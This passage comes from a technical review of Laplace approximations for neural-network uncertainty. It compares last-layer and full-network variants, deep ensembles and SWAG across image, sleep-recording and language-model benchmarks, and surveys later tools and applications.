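| Monte Carlo | 69.4% | 90.6% | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% | 440 MB |

The default lowered confidence by about 7 points but changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs of about 0.5 points. Variational Bayes shows even more clearly that lower confidence doesn't imply better detection, since it was much less confident than the ordinary network but worse at detection. Only the deep ensemble was clearly better at detection.

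The robust variant uses a full matrix built from the gradients for the actual training labels (the empirical Fisher). Its low confidence should be read with a little caution because the group chose this variant after comparing many, partly on the same three unfamiliar datasets. On MNIST, neither version of Laplace improved detection. The AUROC was 96.5% for the ordinary network, 96.2% for the default and 96.4% for the robust variant.

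On familiar images, the default had the lowest expected calibration error of all the methods and kept the ordinary network's accuracy. On rotated digits and artificially corrupted photographs, every Bayesian method was better calibrated than the ordinary network. The robust variant did best on these altered images but was slightly less well calibrated than the default on familiar ones.

Laplace also required far less computation than the other alternatives to the ordinary network. With the probit formula, it needs only one pass through the network, so its prediction time was essentially the same as the ordinary network's. Deep ensembles, variational Bayes and the Monte Carlo method took two to five times as long as the ordinary network. SWAG nearly doubled the training time and took more than ten times as long to make predictions.

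### More realistic changes in the data

Daxberger and colleagues then turned to WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. They used five of its datasets:

- tissue images from different hospitals, in which the task is to find tumours
- satellite images from different years and regions, to classify land use
- online comments that mention different demographic groups, to detect toxicity
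- product reviews by different customers, to judge sentiment
- satellite images of different countries, to estimate household wealth.

The benchmark's creators had already trained networks for these tasks, including language models for the comments and reviews. The library was meant for this situation, since retraining such networks with a more elaborate Bayesian method would have taken a lot of computation. The group added last-layer Laplace and tuned the prior precision only on validation data from the training distribution. It departed from the library's defaults by using a full covariance matrix for four of the five datasets and averaging 10,000 samples for each prediction.

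Overall, Laplace was much better calibrated than the original networks and about as well calibrated as deep ensembles and temperature scaling. This is good evidence that the method can improve calibration outside small image benchmarks. But temperature scaling achieved similar results on the four classification tasks with a single fitted constant and no Hessian. It does not apply to the wealth estimates, which are numbers rather than classes. The ensembles were also improvised from networks that the benchmark's creators had trained in different ways. These tests measured calibration under moderate changes, not the networks' ability to detect inputs from new classes.

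### Later tools and corrections

Hennig's group has since built a second library, laplax, for the JAX framework. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* and intend it for researchers who want to modify the method. The library never has to store the whole Hessian, because it can work with products of the Hessian and vectors. When the paper appeared, the library did not yet include KFAC, the default in the older library.

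A small demonstration in the paper supports the README's warning. Weber and colleagues trained a three-layer network on noisy points from a sine curve and compared 32 combinations of settings. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, ranged from 0.45 to 4.36. When they treated all the weights as uncertain and used a full Hessian and the same tuning method, it was 0.90 for the network made linear in its weights and 4.36 for the original network with sampled weights.

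The group has also revised its view of how to turn uncertain scores into class probabilities. The Laplace bridge, which Marius Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig had proposed for Bayesian networks, avoids sampling by matching the Gaussian to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. For C classes with mean scores μ and variances v, the Dirichlet's parameters are

αᵢ = (1/vᵢ) × (1 − 2/C + (exp(μᵢ)/C²) Σⱼ exp(−μⱼ))

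and the averaged probability of class i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α's. This has an awkward consequence. If every class has the same variance, the variance cancels out of the averaged probabilities. With two classes, the result is then exactly the ordinary softmax, however uncertain the scores are. Later versions shrink the scores when the total variance is large, which restores some of the effect.

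Mucsányi and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, concluded that the Laplace bridge "severely underperforms Monte Carlo sampling". But the laplax paper, which shares two authors with theirs, describes the bridge as often giving the best calibrated probabilities when variances are large. Earlier experiments by Daxberger and colleagues support the conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues.

Mucsányi and colleagues propose replacing the softmax itself. Their network applies the logistic function to each class's score separately and then divides the results by their total. The two-class probit approximation then works for each class, so no sampling is needed:

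p(class c) ≈ σ(μ_c / √(1 + (π/8)v_c)) / Σⱼ σ(μⱼ / √(1 + (π/8)vⱼ))

With three classes and mean scores of 3, −3 and −3, confidence falls from 91% to 58% when each variance rises from 0 to 20. Another version replaces the logistic function with the probit function Φ, which makes the average for each class exact before the final division.

They tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 50-layer network and last-layer Laplace. With the logistic version, the expected calibration error was 1.01% using the formula and 1.53% using 1,000 random samples. Using 100 samples also gave 1.53%, so more samples would not have closed the gap. Sampling converges on the true average, so the formula's errors seem to have improved calibration by luck. With the probit version, the two methods were almost equal, at 1.14% and 1.18%.

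The group also measured how well the networks could detect mildly corrupted photographs. For the logistic version, the AUROC was 63.5% with the formula and 63.2% with sampling. A score based on a new Dirichlet approximation raised it to 63.9%. These gains are very small, though the images are hard to detect because they still show familiar objects.

Across Laplace and two other methods that give Gaussian scores, the new networks were better calibrated on ImageNet than softmax networks. Part of this improvement comes from the training objective rather than from Bayesian averaging. The new networks learn a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and Mucsányi and colleagues found that training them this way brought gains even without any uncertainty about the scores.

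The new approach is also somewhat less convenient than the original method. The group started from a network trained with a softmax and trained it for another 50 passes through ImageNet with the new output. In return, the approach avoids sampling, which adds only modestly to the running time of large networks. Drawing 1,000 sets of scores added about 7% to the time of one pass through the 50-layer network. The time saved matters more on small devices, where the network takes less time to run.

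## Independent tests and use by other researchers

Two 2026 studies by researchers outside Hennig's group provide evidence about how well last-layer Laplace works. One found that treating only the last layer as uncertain works about as well as treating the whole network as uncertain. The other found that last-layer Laplace barely changed an ordinary network's predictions.

### Whether the last layer is enough

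Last-layer methods treat a network's features as certain, and many researchers assumed that this shortcut made the uncertainty estimates worse. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, put the assumption to the test. They first replace the trained network f with a version that is linear in its weights:

f̃(x) = f(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

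Here θ̂ is the list of trained weights and J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to them. With a Gaussian prior on θ, the output becomes a Gaussian process. Before any data are seen, the covariance between its values at two inputs is proportional to the kernel k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. If only the last layer varies, J(x) is the list of features, so the kernel compares two inputs by their features. If all the weights vary, the kernel also reflects how the features could change.

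Wilson and colleagues compared the two kernels by their free energy, the negative log marginal likelihood, where lower is better. They analysed networks with random, untrained weights and let the layer width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. The targets were pure Gaussian noise. No model can predict noise better than the noise's own distribution, so the free energy per example cannot fall below (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42.

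Both kernels reach this minimum when the network is very wide compared with the number of examples, if the prior precision is right and the assumed noise variance is below 1. When examples far outnumber features, only the full-network kernel can reach it. The last-layer kernel has at most as many independent directions as the layer has features, so it cannot fit a much larger number of arbitrary targets.

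Many real networks fall under this exception. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, has 2,048 features in its last layer, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Wilson and colleagues therefore trained small networks and recalculated the free energy during training. The last-layer kernel started out worse than the full-network kernel but ended up better, including on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the most common situation, the support comes from these experiments, not the theorem. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU networks.

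### Experiments on images and film reviews

For larger networks, Wilson and colleagues used a method that needs no Hessian instead of the standard Laplace recipe. They started the linear model from weights drawn at random around the trained ones, then trained it to reproduce the original network's outputs on the training data. This training corrects the weights in directions that the data determine and leaves the random starting values in the other directions. Repeating the process, usually ten times, gives a set of models that agree on familiar inputs and can disagree elsewhere.

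They scored each method by the variance of the top class's probability across its models. The table gives AUROCs for separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The standard Laplace column shows last-layer Laplace with a KFAC Hessian and marginal likelihood tuning. Each ensemble has ten networks.

| Training images (unfamiliar images) | Full network | Last layer | Standard last-layer Laplace | Deep ensemble |
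|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (digits) | 97.7% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 79.2% | 83.8% | 67.9% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet (plants) | 79.6% | 77.3% | not tested | not tested |

Deep ensembles did best overall, with some exceptions such as CIFAR-100. The choice of score greatly affects the results there. When Wilson and colleagues used mutual information, another measure of disagreement between the models, standard last-layer Laplace rose from 67.9% to 87.6%, close to the ensemble's 89.1%.

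They concluded that there was no practical difference between the last-layer and full-network versions. That is a fair summary for spotting wrong predictions on familiar images, where the last-layer version did slightly better on average. On unfamiliar images, the full-network version did better in six of eight combinations of network and dataset when scored by variance, and in seven when scored by mutual information. The average gap was under 2% and these results have no error bars, but one would expect a gap in this direction if the features are themselves uncertain.

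The last-layer version was far faster on large networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it took 34 seconds, compared with nearly eight minutes for the full-network version and 48 hours for the ensemble.

Wilson and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for distinguishing its correct predictions from its mistakes was 0.823 with the last layer alone and 0.842 with the full network, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71 GB. This experiment did not include unfamiliar kinds of text.

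### A test on sleep recordings

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks on 169 day-long brain and muscle recordings from ordinary laboratory mice to classify each four-second window as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They tested the networks on similar mice and on five datasets that differed from the training data: mice with a form of narcolepsy, two groups of mice from other laboratories, mutant mice from another laboratory, and rats.

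The study compared nine Bayesian or ensemble methods on two network designs, U-Sleep and a convolutional network with a recurrent layer (CNN-GRU). The table shows averages over the five shifted datasets. Log predictive density is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so values closer to zero are better. The AUROC measures how well the entropy of the predictions separates shifted recordings from familiar ones.

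| | U-Sleep density | U-Sleep AUROC | CNN-GRU density | CNN-GRU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | −0.481 | 72% | −0.423 | 75% |
| Temperature scaling | −0.460 | 71% | −0.396 | 77% |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.481 | 72% | −0.423 | 75% |
| SWAG | −0.376 | 82% | −0.361 | 83% |
| Deep ensemble | −0.299 | 81% | −0.347 | 81% |

Last-layer Laplace gave the same results as the ordinary network to every reported digit, on both familiar and shifted data. Even temperature scaling changed the probabilities more. The ensembles, again of ten networks, improved both the accuracy and the probabilities.

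One possible cause is the prior variance. Sørensen and colleagues chose the value that gave the ordinary network the best classification score on validation data, then kept it for the Laplace approximation. They used 0.000094 for U-Sleep and 0.00028 for CNN-GRU. The posterior variance of a weight cannot exceed its prior variance, so the variance of a raw score is at most the prior variance times the squared length of the feature vector. If that length were 10, the variance for U-Sleep would be at most 0.0094. At that variance, the two-class formula would reduce a score of 4 to 3.99, and confidence would stay at 98%. The feature vector would need a length of about 100 for the variance to reach 1.

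The amount of training data may have added to the effect, since 3.5 million labelled windows would narrow the posterior further.

Sørensen and colleagues do not explain the match, so both explanations are inferences from their published settings. Refitting the approximation with a separately tuned prior precision, which the laplace library allows, would test the first. For most of the other methods, they did tune a method-specific setting, such as SWAG's learning rate. Their result is therefore good evidence that last-layer Laplace can have no effect when people carry over the prior from training, but weak evidence about how well a tuned version would perform on these recordings.

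### Why the two findings are compatible

Wilson and colleagues compared a last-layer method with a full-network method, while Sørensen and colleagues compared a last-layer method with an ordinary network. A match between two Bayesian methods does not show whether either improves on an ordinary network. Wilson and colleagues had no ordinary network among their baselines, and their main scores could not have included one, because a single network gives only one prediction and so has no variance.

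A very narrow posterior also affects the scores differently. Multiplying every variance by the same small number leaves the ranking of inputs by variance almost unchanged, so the AUROC in the first study would barely fall. But the averaged probabilities would move back towards those of the ordinary network, and so would the entropy that Sørensen and colleagues used to detect shifted recordings. Last-layer Laplace may have contained useful information about which recordings were unfamiliar without visibly changing the predictions.

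### Earlier objections and later evidence

Ensembles are usually thought to work well because networks trained from different starting points arrive at different solutions, whereas a Laplace approximation covers only the area around one solution. In 2023, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues examined this difference in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, using the WILDS datasets on which Daxberger and colleagues had tested Laplace. Combining approximations around several solutions generally improved accuracy and calibration, but ensembles worked less well for fine-tuning large language models.

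The sleep study supports the advantage of using several solutions, but being confined to one solution cannot by itself explain why last-layer Laplace had no effect. SWAG also stays near one solution, yet it achieved most of the ensemble's improvement on CNN-GRU and more than half of it on U-Sleep. Some of SWAG's gain came from further training and from averaging the weights, which Laplace does not do. Sørensen and colleagues also fitted a SWAG Gaussian around each of ten solutions. This combination had the best average rank for log predictive density, though it did not beat the plain ensemble consistently. They did not try the same with Laplace approximations.

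A different objection is that better Bayesian averaging may not help at all when the data change. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, approximated the true posterior much more closely than practical methods do, using a sampling method that requires an extreme amount of computation. The resulting networks did well on familiar data but generalised poorly to shifted data.

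*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by Izmailov and other co-authors, traced this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. If a pixel is always black in training, for example, the posterior for its weights is the same as the prior, so sampled networks respond at random when the pixel is lit in a corrupted image. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls such weights to zero, and the follow-up found that many approximations that need little compute also avoid the problem.

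A Laplace approximation is centred on the trained weights, so undetermined weights mainly lower its confidence, as intended.

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) raised a problem with the Laplace approximation's assumption that training has reached a minimum of the loss. In practice, people often stop training earlier. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the scale of the weights before them. Weight decay can then keep shrinking those weights without affecting the predictions, so the loss has no true minimum. These problems particularly distort the marginal likelihood, which the laplace library uses by default to tune the prior. The paper recommended calculating the marginal likelihood at the optimum of the linear model instead.

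Wilson and colleagues' sampling method avoids the first problem in classification. It fits linear models to the trained network's own outputs, which the trained weights reproduce exactly, so those weights are a minimum by construction. Pal and Rai's rebalancing of weights, also from 2026, addresses the related dependence on scale.

### What other researchers use it for

In 2023, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA, an early application of Laplace approximations to language models. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Laplace-LoRA fits the Gaussian to all these added weights, not just to a last layer. It considerably improved the calibration of fine-tuned models.

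Engineers have also used last-layer Laplace to decide where to collect data. In *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) reconstruct maps of radio signal strength from a few measurements. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, fills in the rest of the map. The Laplace approximation estimates the model's uncertainty at each location, and the researchers take the next measurements where it is high, spacing them out. They chose the Laplace approximation because retraining the model would take a lot of computation and some other Bayesian methods would make predictions too slow. They report better maps than with the methods they compared against. This use depends mainly on ranking locations correctly, so it does not require well-calibrated probabilities.

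In *CLAPS* (2025), Kim, Choi and colleagues applied the method to conformal regression, which attaches an interval to each numerical prediction. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set the overall width, so that about 90% of intervals, say, contain the true value. They do not determine which predictions should get the wider intervals. Kim and colleagues make each width proportional to the square root of

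v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)

where h²(x) is the noise the network expects at input x, φ(x) is the list of features, and Σ is the last-layer covariance. The second term is larger where similar training examples are scarce.

On eight real datasets, adding this term made the intervals 1.3% narrower on average, with coverage still close to 90%. For the 20% of test inputs least like the training data, the average width barely changed, but coverage rose by half a percentage point. Kim and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They also prove that the Laplace term shrinks toward zero as the training data provide more information about the features, which fits the second explanation for the sleep results.

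### Uncertainty in language-model rankings

The most striking claim from an application concerns benchmarks for language models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, started from a neural network that estimates the ability of each language model and the properties of each test question. The probability of a correct answer is

c + (d − c) σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of guessing correctly is c, and d is the highest achievable success rate. A last-layer Laplace approximation then adds uncertainty to the estimates.

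The data covered 12 models and 29,309 questions. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be ranked with more than 95% probability, and Mandujano Reyes concluded that most differences on the leaderboard were not statistically distinguishable.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the posterior is too wide. When Mandujano Reyes ranked the models by their accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the order agreed with the full ranking for about 94% of pairs on average. Such agreement would be very unlikely if almost none of the pairs could be told apart using a set of questions nearly 30 times as large. The paper's calibration checks do not show whether the posterior is too wide, because they test predictions about individual answers and not the width of the intervals for ability.

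In those checks, however, the expected calibration error was 18% to 26% when both a and b were uncertain, and fitting the approximation to ten times as much data did not help. The formula multiplies a by b, which compounds their uncertainty. With a held fixed, the error fell to about 8%. Mandujano Reyes also used the posterior to select informative questions. This usually worked better than selecting them without the posterior, but no better than choosing questions at random.

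### How a 2026 survey rates the method

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), rates last-layer Laplace "low" for detecting unfamiliar inputs and "medium" for calibration. Low means close to or below the baseline of flagging inputs on which the network has low confidence, and medium means clearly above that baseline but below deep ensembles. The survey rates deep ensembles "high" on both.

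The only source given for the rating is the 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues, so the rating is not independent evidence. It does match the small changes in AUROC that the paper and *Laplace Redux* reported for unfamiliar photographs. However, the survey's timeline describes the 2020 paper's method as one that "fixes ReLU overconfidence far from data", while the survey's main text says only that the method measurably reduces overconfidence.

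Gillis and Trappenberg rate several other methods that need only one pass through a network higher for detection. One of them, SNGP, constrains the network during training so that inputs far from the training data also have features far from familiar ones, and uses an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. This helps with unfamiliar inputs whose features would otherwise look familiar, a weakness of last-layer Laplace. However, SNGP has to be built in during training, so it cannot simply be added to a finished network.
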